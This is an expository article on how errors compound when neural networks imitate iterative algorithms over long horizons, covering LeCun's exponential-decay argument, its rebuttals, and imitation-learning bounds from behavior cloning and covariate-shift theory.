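# Compounding error when neural networks imitate iterative algorithms over long horizons

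## What it means for a network to imitate a procedure

An iterative algorithm stores some information and changes it by the same rule over and over. The stored information is the algorithm's state, and the rule is its update. Long division works this way, and so do sorting routines, the controllers that keep aircraft level, and the procedures that train neural networks. A running sum is about the smallest example. The state starts at s₀ = 0, a number xₜ arrives at each step, and the update is

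sₜ = sₜ₋₁ + xₜ

With the inputs 4, −7 and 12, the totals are 4, −3 and 9. The algorithm needs only the current total and the next number to continue. The number of steps in a run is its horizon, H.

A neural network can learn the update from recorded runs of the algorithm. The algorithm is then the teacher and the network is the learner. In other settings, the teacher may be a human expert or a controller. Each recorded step gives one training example, such as a total of 4 and an input of −7 paired with the target output −3. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the recorded ones. Researchers call this behavior cloning when the recordings pair a teacher's states with the teacher's actions. They use the term teacher forcing to stress that the previous state in every example comes from the recording rather than from the network's own earlier output.

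Recording an algorithm's steps gives a network guidance that inputs and final answers alone do not provide. *Reasoning Algorithmically in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of the Neural Turing Machine, a 2014 network with an external memory, whose results varied a lot because its training included no guidance on how the target algorithm would use that memory. The remedy is to add a term to the training loss for each recorded intermediate state, called a hint. Hints also distinguish between similar algorithms. For example, two sorting routines return the same sorted list but pass through different half-sorted ones.

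After training, the network no longer has the recordings to work from. It runs on its own outputs, each becoming part of the next input, in what is called a rollout. Suppose the network adds −7 to 4 and writes −4 instead of −3. When it then adds 12, it correctly computes −4 + 12 = 8, but the total should be 9. Even if it makes no more mistakes, every later total will be one too low.

That run shows why researchers need two measures, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) define in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* for this kind of task. Step accuracy is the share of updates that are correct given the state before them, even if that state was wrong. Task accuracy is the share of whole runs without a mistake. The learner above got two of its three steps right but failed the task. Training optimizes something close to step accuracy, while users usually care about task accuracy. According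 to *A Brief Introduction to Generative Models* (2021), the major weakness of this approach is that the one-step loss is often a poor guide to long-run error, because the effects of fed-back mistakes never appear in training.

### Where the state lives

The running total has to sit somewhere between one step and the next, and where it sits affects how mistakes travel.

A network can store the intermediate state of a procedure in the text it writes. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models to write out long addition in a "scratchpad". For 29 + 57, one line records that 9 + 7 leaves 6 and carries 1, and the next that 2 + 5 + 1 makes 8. The model reads the carry back from its own text. The training problems had up to eight digits. On nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger models with one did better than smaller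 ones. Nye and colleagues also expected writing to limit the build-up of small errors, because the model must write a definite symbol at each step. A slightly inaccurate internal value still comes out as "6", so the inaccuracy doesn't carry over to the next step, though the model still occasionally writes a wrong digit. The network in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (2025) gets the same benefit by rounding its state vector after every step.

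A network can also keep the running total internally, as an unrounded vector of activations. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) built recurrent networks, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly to their own internal values. They trained the networks on 32-bit strings to compute a running sum modulo two, which tells whether the number of ones up to each position is odd or even. The only training targets were the final answers. The networks solved 25 to 35% of 40-bit strings with the number of iterations used in training, and more than 90% with extra iterations. Their intermediate guesses settled on the early bits first and the late ones last, much as they would for a person working from left to right. So a network trained only on final answers can sometimes learn a procedure that extends to longer strings.

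The state may also be implicit in the history. A list of chess moves determines the position of every piece, but a player who has only the list must reconstruct the board. In the discussion under *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a 2023 forum post, one commenter describes a game in which GPT-4 worked from the move list. It played legal and decent chess for more than twenty moves, then offered three continuations that were all illegal, mostly because it had the king and rooks on the wrong squares. If the list itself is correct, an earlier misreading need not spoil the next reconstruction, but the reconstruction gets longer with every move.

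Real systems mix these arrangements. In an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, a language model receives a dictionary that assigns integers to five-letter words. Each turn, it receives one or more words and reports the running sum of their integers. The context contains all the words and the model's earlier totals, so it could in principle continue from the last total or start again from zero.

### The constant-error-rate formula

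The simplest model of failure ignores all of this. Let each step succeed with probability p, independently of the others, and let no error ever be repaired. The chance of a clean run is then p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. Setting p^H = 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the 50% horizon, the length at which half of all runs have failed:

H = ln 0.5 / ln p

For any other success rate, replace 0.5 with that rate.

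| Step accuracy p | 50% horizon (steps) | 90% horizon (steps) | Chance of a clean 100-step run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 7 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 105 | 90% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,054 | 99% |

When p is close to one, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues draw an optimistic conclusion from this. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps, yet it makes feasible runs ten times longer. (The time horizons that people quote for AI agents are a different quantity, measured in the working time of a skilled human.)

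Strictly, compounding error is growth in total error beyond what the same one-step mistakes would cause if the teacher supplied every state. People often use the term for the p^H curve, but that formula includes no compounding error because it assumes the same error rate at step 500 as at step 1. Under this formula, longer runs fail more often only because they contain more chances to fail.

### LeCun's argument

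The formula became famous as an argument against language models. These models are autoregressive, meaning that they produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token joins the input for the next. On 24 March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke at a debate announced by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness as *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* His slides included the claim that autoregressive models are "doomed".

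The slide reappears in LeCun's *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard. In it, e is the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, so an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. This is p^H with p = 1 − e and H = n. LeCun concludes that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and he wants a redesigned system that plans by searching over possible actions in a learned model of the world. He was still making the argument at a seminar in September 2025, according to the news site PPC Land.

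The algebra is correct, but the argument assumes that errors are independent, occur at a constant rate, and are never repaired. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

The dispute over LeCun's curve is about how the failure rate changes as a run goes on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general formula, in which the chance of surviving N steps is the product of (1 − λₜ) over all steps, where λₜ is the chance of an irreversible failure at step t given that none has happened earlier. This holds for any process, including one with dependent errors. LeCun's curve is the special case in which λₜ is the same number e at every step. If λₜ instead shrinks like c/t, the chance of survival falls roughly as N^(−c), more slowly than exponentially,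 and if λₜ shrinks fast enough, the chance of survival levels off above zero.

### The reply in "Beyond Exponential Decay"

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, answer that the rate is far from uniform. On their account a text of n tokens contains k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, whose correctness depends on distant context. The rest follow from grammar and from what the text has already established. This gives two error rates:

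P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

They argue that the number of key tokens, k, grows more slowly than the total number of tokens, n, and that the error rate on non-key tokens, e_non, approaches zero as context accumulates. If k grows like log n, reliability decays as a power of n. If k grows like √n, the decay is a stretched exponential, and if k stops growing, reliability stops falling. With 10,000 tokens and a 1% error rate, the chance of a correct text is about 10^(−44) if every token counts, but 37% if only √n = 100 tokens count and the others are error-free.

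The weak point in Arbuzov and colleagues' argument is their hypothesis that k grows more slowly than n. The measurement they rely on found that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend on distant context. If that share is fixed, k grows in proportion to n, and the exponential remains with a smaller constant. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. They also cite the gain in accuracy on math problems from sampling several answers and taking a majority vote. This is weak evidence, because independent errors would scatter the wrong answers and a vote could still find the right one.

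The reply is even weaker for iterative procedures. A running sum of 1,000 numbers contains 1,000 additions, and a mistake in any of them spoils the total, so k equals H. The follow-up by Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), *The Architecture of Errors*, concedes that reliability remains hard to achieve where the number of difficult decisions grows with the task. It re-examines the best-known cases of steep decline and finds that accuracy falls with features of the task, such as the number of facts or the size of the computation, more than with token count. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a related result. In its model, accumulated error has an upper bound when each part of the output depends only on nearby parts, and a lower bound when the dependencies are dense and long-range.

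The assumption that errors are never repaired is weaker. In the forum discussion of *Contra LeCun*, one commenter points out that a model reasoning in text can write a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes to test this by checking whether data on success versus length fit LeCun's curve better or worse than a model in which runs can go wrong and recover. Wang and colleagues illustrate a model with recovery using made-up numbers. A clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03 per step, and a run contaminated by an error fails permanently with probability 0.05 per step. Without recovery, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If each contaminated run also has a 25% chance per step of recovering, about 60% survive.

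In one test on AI agents, the independence formula, which multiplies subtask success rates, predicted performance on long chains poorly. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) had 19 language models carry out chains of up to 20 dependent subtasks in simulated business software, and also measured success on each subtask alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single subtasks, which predicts a pass rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but its actual rate was 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final subtask and the earlier ones that later work depends on. Successful runs on the longest chains typically used about 14 calls to the software, fewer than one per nominal subtask, so the true exponent was probably well below 20. Wan and colleagues suggest that the rest of the gap arises because a model that handles the start of a chain tends to handle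 the rest.

The estimate p^H can also be too high. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy dropped as runs got longer.

### Four causes

A falling success curve does not reveal what made it fall, and at least four different things can.

Isolated slips are the errors the formula describes. The learner has the right update and the right input but occasionally writes a wrong digit. Rerunning the same step would probably give the right result.

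A slip can also put the learner in a state unlike any it trained on. If all the recorded totals had three digits and one slip turned 341 into 3,412, the next addition would be no harder in principle, but the learner would never have trained on a four-digit total and might produce one even less like its training data. This difference between the states in the training data and those in the rollout is called covariate shift, and it can make errors compound in the strict sense. Another participant in the 2023 discussion thought this was the better version of LeCun's case, because human text gives a model few examples of how to recover from the kinds of mistakes it makes. This concern does not depend on (1 − e)^n being correct.

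A learner's earlier errors can cause new ones if they remain in its input, even when the current state is ordinary. A language model's input includes a long record of what it has already written, and training has taught it to continue a text in the same manner. A record full of wrong sums is therefore evidence that more wrong sums should follow. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) suggests this may be why two models often got the last digit wrong when writing out a whole answer themselves, but became more accurate and more confident about that digit when the preceding digits were correct. Sinha and colleagues call this tendency self-conditioning and tested it by inserting errors into the record.

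The last cause is that the learner acquired a different update rule from the algorithm's. A learner trained only on small totals may have learned a rule that adds correctly but drops any carry into the thousands. It matches the teacher on every recorded run. Its first failure may come late in a rollout and look like accumulated error, but it would fail at that step even if given a perfect state and a perfect history. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) uses this distinction to criticize the snowballing argument, which explains how a model can fail to execute a plan at run time but doesn't address whether the model learned the plan in training.

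## How one-step errors add up over a run

Of these four causes, covariate shift has the most developed theory. It comes from imitation learning, the study of how to copy a teacher's actions from recordings. The central question is how much worse a learner will do than its teacher in a rollout, given how often the two disagree on the recorded states.

### The quadratic bound

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose the teacher always chooses the same action in the same state, and each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. The learner's one-step error rate, e, is how often its action differs from the teacher's, averaged over the H steps of the teacher's own runs.

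Now start the teacher and the learner in the same state, and let the environment respond identically whenever their actions are identical. The two runs coincide until the first disagreement. Up to that point the learner is in the teacher's states, where its chance of disagreeing averages e per step, so the chance of any disagreement during the run is at most eH. After a disagreement the learner may be in a state that no recording contains. Training guarantees nothing there, and in the worst case the learner loses every remaining step, of which there are at most H. Therefore

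expected extra cost ≤ eH × H = eH²

H is squared because a longer run has more chances for an error and more steps that can go wrong after one. On the teacher's own states, the same error rate would produce only eH wrong actions, and the extra factor of H is compounding error in the strict sense.

In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) work through the case in which one error ruins every later step. If errors are independent, the first one falls on step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1) and ruins the H − t + 1 steps from there to the end. The expected loss is the sum of e(1 − e)^(t−1)(H − t + 1) over all t. When eH is small, this is about eH²/2, half the bound of eH², because the first error, if there is one, falls on average about halfway through the run. With e = 0.001 and H = 100, the expected loss is about 5 steps. If each error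 ruined only its own step, it would be 0.1 steps.

| Horizon H | Loss if each error costs one step | Quadratic estimate eH²/2 | Actual loss if one error ruins the rest | Share of the run lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 5 | 4.9 | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 368 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50,000 | 9,001 | 90% |

(All rows use e = 0.001.)

The quadratic estimate fails once H approaches 1/e, which is 1,000 steps here. A run cannot lose more steps than it has, so the full bound is the smaller of H and eH². Beyond that point, the loss grows in proportion to H again because the learner completes about 1,000 correct steps on average and loses the rest.

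At this error rate, the p^H formula predicts that about 90% of 100-step runs contain no errors. If the task pays one point for an error-free run and zero otherwise, the expected loss is about 0.1, or eH. The H² term appears only when every step has its own reward, so some of the disagreement about how fast errors compound comes from different scoring rules.

Quadratic growth doesn't require that one error ruin everything. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example that Kääriäinen published in 2006. In it, a learner that errs with probability e when given the correct previous output makes, on average,

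H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2e)^(H+1))/(4e) + 1/2

mistakes when it runs on its own outputs. A running sum modulo two gives exactly this count. One slip makes every later total wrong, a second slip makes them right again, and the total at step t is wrong whenever the number of slips so far is odd. With e = 0.001 and H = 100 the formula gives 4.7 wrong totals, nearly as many as in the example without any repair. On very long runs it levels off at half the steps wrong, as it would for a learner that guessed.

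A cloned learner also does not benefit from its teacher's ability to recover easily from errors. The teacher seldom needed to recover, so its recordings contain few examples of recovery, and the learner has to continue by itself. When errors are recoverable, training on the states the learner reaches can reduce error growth to linear in H, as discussed in a later section.

### How many recordings a learner needs

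The quadratic bound takes the error rate e as given. Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example shows that a learner with that error rate could fail badly, but not that cloning would produce such a learner. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that on this example, a learner that has seen a single run of the teacher does as well as the teacher.

So they asked a different question: given n recorded runs, how small can any method make the loss? They studied tabular problems, which have a finite list of |S| states and let the teacher make a separate choice for every combination of state and step. Their answer is that for every learner there is some problem on which it loses at least on the order of

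|S|H² / n

steps, up to the ceiling of H.

In the constructed problem, most states are rare, and each rare state appears at a given step with probability 1/(n + 1). The teacher's action leads to a new random draw of the next state, while any other action leads to a dead end that gives no reward for the rest of the run. A given rare state has more than a one in three chance of never appearing at a given step in any of the n recordings, and when that happens the learner can only guess the teacher's action. This forces an error rate of order |S|/n, and each error loses all the remaining reward.

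Letting the learner question the teacher during its own runs does not help on this problem, because a wrong action puts the learner in the dead end, where it can learn nothing more about the other states. Behavior cloning achieves a loss of order |S|H²/n on every tabular problem with a deterministic teacher, so in the worst case no method improves on it by more than a constant factor without knowing the environment's transition probabilities. Rajaraman and colleagues give an algorithm that uses these probabilities to plan for the states missing from the recordings, and its loss is at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/n.

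By this result, a learner would need about 100 × |S| × H recordings, leaving out constants, to keep the loss below 1% of a run. With 50 states and 100 steps, that is half a million. However, the tabular setting lets the teacher act differently in the same state at different steps, so a recording of what to do in a state at step 3 is no evidence about that state at step 70. Iterative algorithms don't change in this way, since a procedure that adds numbers, for example, adds them the same way at every step.

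### Why one shared rule compounds less

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show how much this matters. They call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and write Π for the set of policies that the learner's weights can express. Regret is the teacher's expected total reward minus the learner's, and R is the range of the total reward over a run. Suppose that the teacher is deterministic, that Π contains the teacher's policy, and that training minimizes the log loss, the standard loss for language models. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

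regret ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

The horizon does not appear. With a million candidate policies, one point for a correct run and δ = 0.05, about 14,000 recordings guarantee a regret below 0.01, whether the runs have 100 steps or 10,000. (Neural networks have infinitely many weight settings, so for them a measure of the class's effective size replaces log |Π|.)

An elementary version of the argument shows where the horizon goes. Assume for the moment that every candidate is deterministic and that training finds one that agrees with every recorded action. Call a candidate bad if it would disagree with the teacher at least once in more than a share q of the teacher's runs. The chance that a bad candidate fits all n recordings is at most (1 − q)^n, which is below exp(−qn). The chance that any bad candidate survives is then at most |Π| exp(−qn). Setting this equal to δ gives

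q = log(|Π|/δ) / n

So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the surviving candidate disagrees with the teacher in at most a fraction q of new runs, and the loss on each such run is at most R. A rule shared across steps can fail at any step of a 500-step rollout, but each 500-step recording also tested that rule at every step.

The older analysis missed this because it bounded the average one-step error by roughly log |Π| / n, then multiplied by H to bound the chance of an error somewhere in the run. Each bound is the best possible by itself, but under the assumptions here their worst cases do not occur together.

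Real networks output probabilities and seldom fit their data perfectly, so Foster and colleagues need a proof that allows for both. Their proof uses a property of the log loss, which for each recorded action is the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability the learner gave that action. Adding these logarithms corresponds to multiplying the probabilities, so the total loss for a run depends only on the probability the learner gives the teacher's whole sequence of actions. Minimizing the log loss is therefore maximum-likelihood estimation over entire runs, even though the code computes the loss step by step.

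The proof measures the gap between learner and teacher with the squared Hellinger distance between their distributions over whole runs:

D² = Σ (√P(run) − √Q(run))²

Here P and Q are the probabilities that the learner and the teacher assign to a run, and the sum is over all possible runs. D² is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no run in common. Standard results on maximum likelihood give D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n, which again does not depend on H. The remaining step is to convert this distance into lost reward.

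Foster and colleagues define ρ as the probability that a run contains at least one disagreement between learner and teacher. The regret is at most Rρ, since a run with a disagreement can lose no more than R. When the teacher is deterministic, ρ is at most 4D². Combining these bounds gives the 8 in the final bound. The argument works because ρ is the same whether the learner or the teacher is in control, as the two runs coincide until they first disagree. The states the learner visits after that, which led to the quadratic bound, don't affect the calculation because the proof already assumes that any run with a disagreement loses the maximum, R.

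Foster and colleagues' summary for deterministic teachers has two columns, and the second recovers the older pessimistic results.

| | One rule shared across steps | A separate rule for each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total reward has range R, whatever the horizon | R log\|Π\| / n | H R log(max\|Πₕ\|) / n |
| Up to one point per step, so R = H | H log\|Π\| / n | H² log(max\|Πₕ\|) / n |

Πₕ is the set of rules available at step h. A learner with a separate rule for each step has H rules to learn instead of one, so log |Π| grows in proportion to H. If the total reward also grows with H, the bound is again quadratic in H. For tabular problems, the bottom right cell is again |S|H²/n, apart from a logarithmic factor, which is consistent with Rajaraman and colleagues. A recurrent network that applies the same block at every step belongs in the left column, and so does a transformer, which uses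 the same weights at every position.

The bound in the bottom left cell also cannot be improved in general. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method loses at least on the order of H/n, even if it can question the teacher and any single mistake is easy to recover from. Interactive training can still help on particular problems. In one of their examples, the teacher's first move is very complicated, but a mistake there is easy to correct on the next step. An interactive learner can get the first move wrong and learn the correction, while a learner that only has recordings must learn the move itself.

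Teachers that act at random are harder to copy. Regret then scales as R√(log |Π| / n), so halving it takes four times as many recordings. With a reward at every step, a learner may need on the order of H² recordings to do anything useful, even with a shared rule. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) lists these rates and warns that the log loss can fail for continuous actions such as motor torques, which a later section discusses.

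### The experiments on Walker2d and BeamRider

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on two tasks, Walker2d and BeamRider, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps. In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure earns reward for moving to the right without falling. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots enemies by choosing one of nine actions at each step based on the screen image. For each task, they used a network already trained by reinforcement learning as the teacher and made it deterministic. They then recorded its behavior and trained a freshly initialized network of the same architecture on the recordings. They scaled rewards so that the teacher's average total reward was one at every horizon.

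The regret was roughly the same at every horizon on Walker2d, and it fell slightly on BeamRider as runs got longer. Foster and colleagues suggest this is because n runs of length H contain nH examples, so longer runs also provide more data.

These conditions are favorable because the learner shares the teacher's architecture, and so can represent it, and because walking for 500 steps takes no more complicated a rule than walking for 50. Two other tasks in the same paper lack the second advantage. In one, a small transformer closes a string of nested brackets in the right order, and its regret rose with the number of brackets it had to supply. In the other, a simple driving game, regret rose slightly. Foster and colleagues attribute both increases to the teacher's rule becoming more complex with H. As support, they show that the size of the teacher network's weights grew too, much more for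 brackets than for driving. That explanation fits the theory, but weight size is only an indirect measure of complexity. The bracket task is the closest of the four to executing an algorithm, since the learner has to keep track of a stack of open brackets.

The theorem compares H-step rollouts with H-step recordings, so it does not guarantee anything about a learner trained on 50-step runs and then run for 500 steps. Such a learner could agree with the teacher on every 50-step run and still be wrong at step 51.

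### When the recordings contain the teacher's own slips

The log-loss guarantee is relative to whichever teacher made the recordings. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study a teacher that follows a good policy but, with probability η at each step, takes its action from a noise distribution instead. The learner must match the good policy without the noise. They prove that the number of recordings needed can grow like (1 − η)^(−H), which is exponential in the horizon H and becomes significant once η exceeds about 1/H. This holds even if the learner knows η and the noise distribution.

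This is because a slip can take the teacher away from the states a clean run would visit. In the worst case, only recordings without an earlier slip show what to do late in a clean run. With η = 0.2, only about one run in 1,000 gets through 31 steps without noise. Sriraman and colleagues used this noise level in one experiment, where the task was to sum 31 numbers modulo 7. A learner that trained on its own rollouts, with the noisy teacher's feedback at each step, did much better than one that cloned recordings. With a clean teacher, the two did about equally well.

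This matters when a network imitates people, who often make mistakes over a long task. It matters less when a network imitates an algorithm, because a correct program produces recordings without errors.

### When the learner cannot match the teacher

The most fragile assumption in the log-loss result is that some setting of the weights reproduces the teacher exactly. A small language model trained to copy a large one usually has no such setting. Nor does a robot with one camera trained to copy a human driver who also watches the mirrors. In such cases, called misspecification, we can at most expect training to find a model that imitates the teacher nearly as well as the best available candidate.

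Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, make this precise with an approximation factor C:

D²(learner, teacher) ≤ C × (smallest D² of any candidate in Π) + sampling error

If C is a constant, a learner with enough data does about as well as the best candidate at any horizon. With log-loss training, C grows at least in proportion to H. In some classes, the best candidate has squared distance ε² from the teacher, but the candidate that minimizes the log loss has squared distance of order ε²H, up to the maximum, however much data is used.

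A made-up example shows how this can happen. A deterministic teacher writes 1,000 tokens, and only two candidates are available. Candidate A copies the teacher perfectly in 999 runs out of 1,000. In the remaining run it goes astray and gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of only 0.1. Candidate B is slightly unsure everywhere and gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 0.998. The average log loss per run is

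A: 0.001 × 1,000 × ln 10 ≈ 2.3

B: 1,000 × ln(1/0.998) ≈ 2.0

Training picks B. But when each candidate writes text by sampling from its own probabilities, A gets about 99.9% of runs right and B only 0.998^1000, or 13.5%. A's single bad run is so improbable under A that it outweighs the 999 good ones. (Always taking the most probable token would rescue B here, but that would not reproduce a teacher whose choices are themselves random.)

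Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every method using a next-token-style objective, meaning any sum of separate losses for each step, has an approximation factor C of at least order H on some problem. Replacing the log loss with another such objective therefore cannot remove the dependence on H. The log loss comes close to this limit when the teacher never gives an action more than W times the probability that a candidate gives it. C is then about H log W, with a further factor that depends on how reliably the training must succeed.

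The general theorem is weaker than it sounds. Its construction uses a separate rule for each step, and the best candidate's squared distance from the teacher is only 2^(−H). At H = 50, this distance is negligible even when multiplied by 50. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a stronger construction as an open problem. The result for the log loss, the objective people use in practice, does not depend on such tiny distances.

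The recordings do contain enough information to do better. A method from statistics called the ρ-estimator achieves a constant C. (Its name has nothing to do with the disagreement probability ρ above.) It compares candidates in pairs by how probable each makes the recorded runs, but first passes the ratio x of the two probabilities through the function

τ(x) = (√(1/x) − 1) / (√(1/x) + 1)

which always lies between −1 and 1. It then chooses the candidate that does best against its strongest rival. One disastrous run can count for no more than one run, so in the example the method would choose A.

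For a neural network, however, this means searching over all weight settings while a second search looks for the strongest rival, and the loss no longer splits into steps. Rohatgi and colleagues consider this impractical. They instead use the estimator to choose among a few networks already trained with the log loss. This takes little compute and makes training more reliable, but it does not remove the factor of H. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can bring C down to slower-than-polynomial growth in H, even for a simple class of models with fixed features. With only two possible tokens, though, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor by any chosen constant.

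Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) argue in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that the growth with H comes from the choice of distance. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between whole runs, which is the learner's expected log loss minus the teacher's. Under this measure, log-loss training has an approximation factor close to 1 at any horizon, and H appears only in the sampling error, which more data can reduce.

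Their theorem is correct, but it does not improve the rollouts. In the example, A's divergence is 2.3 and B's is 2.0, so B is the better candidate by this measure, yet it still fails in 86.5% of its runs. The divergence is a sum over steps, so the best achievable value can grow with H. Xu and colleagues derive guarantees on reward from the square root of the divergence, and for a divergence of 2 that guarantee is vacuous. Hellinger distance is a more relevant measure for a user who cares how many runs come out right.

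Some experimental evidence also points to misspecification. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments on learners that see only part of the state. Behavior cloning's loss grew strongly with the horizon, even when divided by the horizon and by the one-step error rate. The loss grew less for a learner that could also query the teacher on its own states. Foster and colleagues had found little growth on similar tasks when the learner could match its teacher, so the paper suggests that misspecification may be a more basic source of compounding than a shortage of data. Other differences between the two sets of experiments may also contribute.

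### Three regimes of covariate shift

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) gives a classification that helps show which of these results applies to a given learner. The classification is based on whether the learner can represent the teacher and whether the teacher's recordings cover the states the learner will reach. The paper assumes unlimited data, so only these two conditions matter.

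| Regime | Can the learner match the teacher? | Do the teacher's runs cover the learner's states? | Loss from behavior cloning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Goes to zero with enough data |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, within a factor C | At most the smaller of CueH and eH² |
| Hard | No | No | Up to eH² |

(C here is a coverage factor, unrelated to the approximation factor above.)

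In the easy regime, the one-step error rate e can fall to zero, and so can eH². Foster and colleagues' theorem gives the number of recordings this takes. The tabular problems studied by Rajaraman and colleagues also belong here, since a large enough table can hold any teacher's choices. Rajaraman and colleagues show that the amount of data needed can still grow quickly with H if the learner has to learn every step separately.

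In the Goldilocks regime, the learner always makes some errors, but they lead only to states that the teacher also sometimes visits. If the learner enters a state at most C times as often as the teacher does, its error rate in a rollout is at most Ce. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The loss over H steps is then at most CueH, which is linear in the horizon. With e = 0.001, H = 100, C = 5 and u = 1, this bound is 0.5 steps, compared with 10 for the quadratic bound. Spencer and colleagues speculate that many practical problems fall in this regime, and show that access to a simulator can remove the factor C without further help from the teacher.

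The factor C is harder to control for a language model, whose state includes all the text so far. Two models that differ by a factor of at most 1.1 on any single token can differ by a factor of 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000, on a text of 100 tokens. When C is that large, the linear bound is no better than the quadratic one.

In the hard regime, errors take the learner to states the teacher never visits, so no amount of recorded data shows it how to recover. Total error can then actually grow quadratically, as Ross and Bagnell's bound allows. Spencer and colleagues illustrate this feedback with a self-driving car. A human driver who is braking at one moment is nearly always braking at the next, so a learner that can see its own previous action may come to rely on it. This works very well on recorded data, but on the road one mistaken touch of the brake leads the learner to brake again, and the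 car keeps braking.

Spencer and colleagues attribute such failures to ordinary covariate shift, made worse by a feature that predicts the teacher's action well until the learner is the one producing it. Earlier researchers had blamed the learner's confusion about cause and effect. Spencer and colleagues reject that explanation because the learner in those experiments could observe every relevant variable, and cloning would have found the right rule with unlimited data covering every situation. They also found that the benchmarks then common in imitation learning were all in the easy regime, where plain cloning did very well once the network was large enough.

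## Procedures that damp errors and procedures that magnify them

The bounds so far treat each action as either right or wrong. When the state is continuous, such as a temperature or a joint angle, the learner is almost always slightly wrong, and the final error depends on whether later steps shrink or enlarge that initial error.

Let g be the teacher's update and f the learner's, and start both in the same state. After t steps the teacher is in state s, the learner is in state ŝ, and the error is eₜ = |ŝ − s|. The next error is |f(ŝ) − g(s)|. Adding and subtracting f(s) splits it in two:

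eₜ₊₁ ≤ |f(ŝ) − f(s)| + |f(s) − g(s)| ≤ L·eₜ + d

Here d is the largest new error the learner makes in one step from a state on the teacher's run. L is the most by which the learner's update can stretch the gap between two states. Applying the rule H times, starting from zero error, gives

e_H ≤ d(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

| L | Bound after 10 steps | Bound after 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2d | 2d |
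| 1 | 10d | 100d |
| 1.1 | 16d | about 138,000d |

With L = 0.5, every old error halves at each step, so the total settles at 2d however long the run. With L = 1, errors add up, reaching 100d after 100 steps. If they are independent and as often positive as negative, they partly cancel, and the typical total is closer to 10d. With L = 1.1, every old error grows by 10% at each step, so the early errors dominate the total.

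The benefit of better training also depends on L. For the same final error, cutting d to a tenth allows runs ten times as long if L = 1, but only about 24 more steps if L = 1.1.

The L in this derivation is the learner's. Adding and subtracting g(ŝ) instead gives the same formula with the teacher's L, but then d must cover the learner's mistakes in the states the learner reaches, which brings back covariate shift.

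### A square root, a running sum and a branch

Newton's method finds the square root of a number a by repeating

xₜ₊₁ = (xₜ + a/xₜ) / 2

Newton's method for finding the square root of a replaces a guess x with (x + a/x)/2. For a = 2 and a first guess of 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422. An error of e in the current guess becomes e²/(2x) in the next. Suppose a network imitating this method has reached 1.4142 and writes 1.5142 by mistake. The next correct step gives 1.4175, and the one after that is within 0.00001 of the answer. The network's final error is therefore little more than the error it makes in its last step.

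The correction works because every step uses the true value of a. If the network also had to copy a from step to step, and once copied 2 as 2.1, the later steps would converge to 1.449, the square root of 2.1.

A running sum has L = 1 exactly, because nothing in the later inputs shows what the total should have been.

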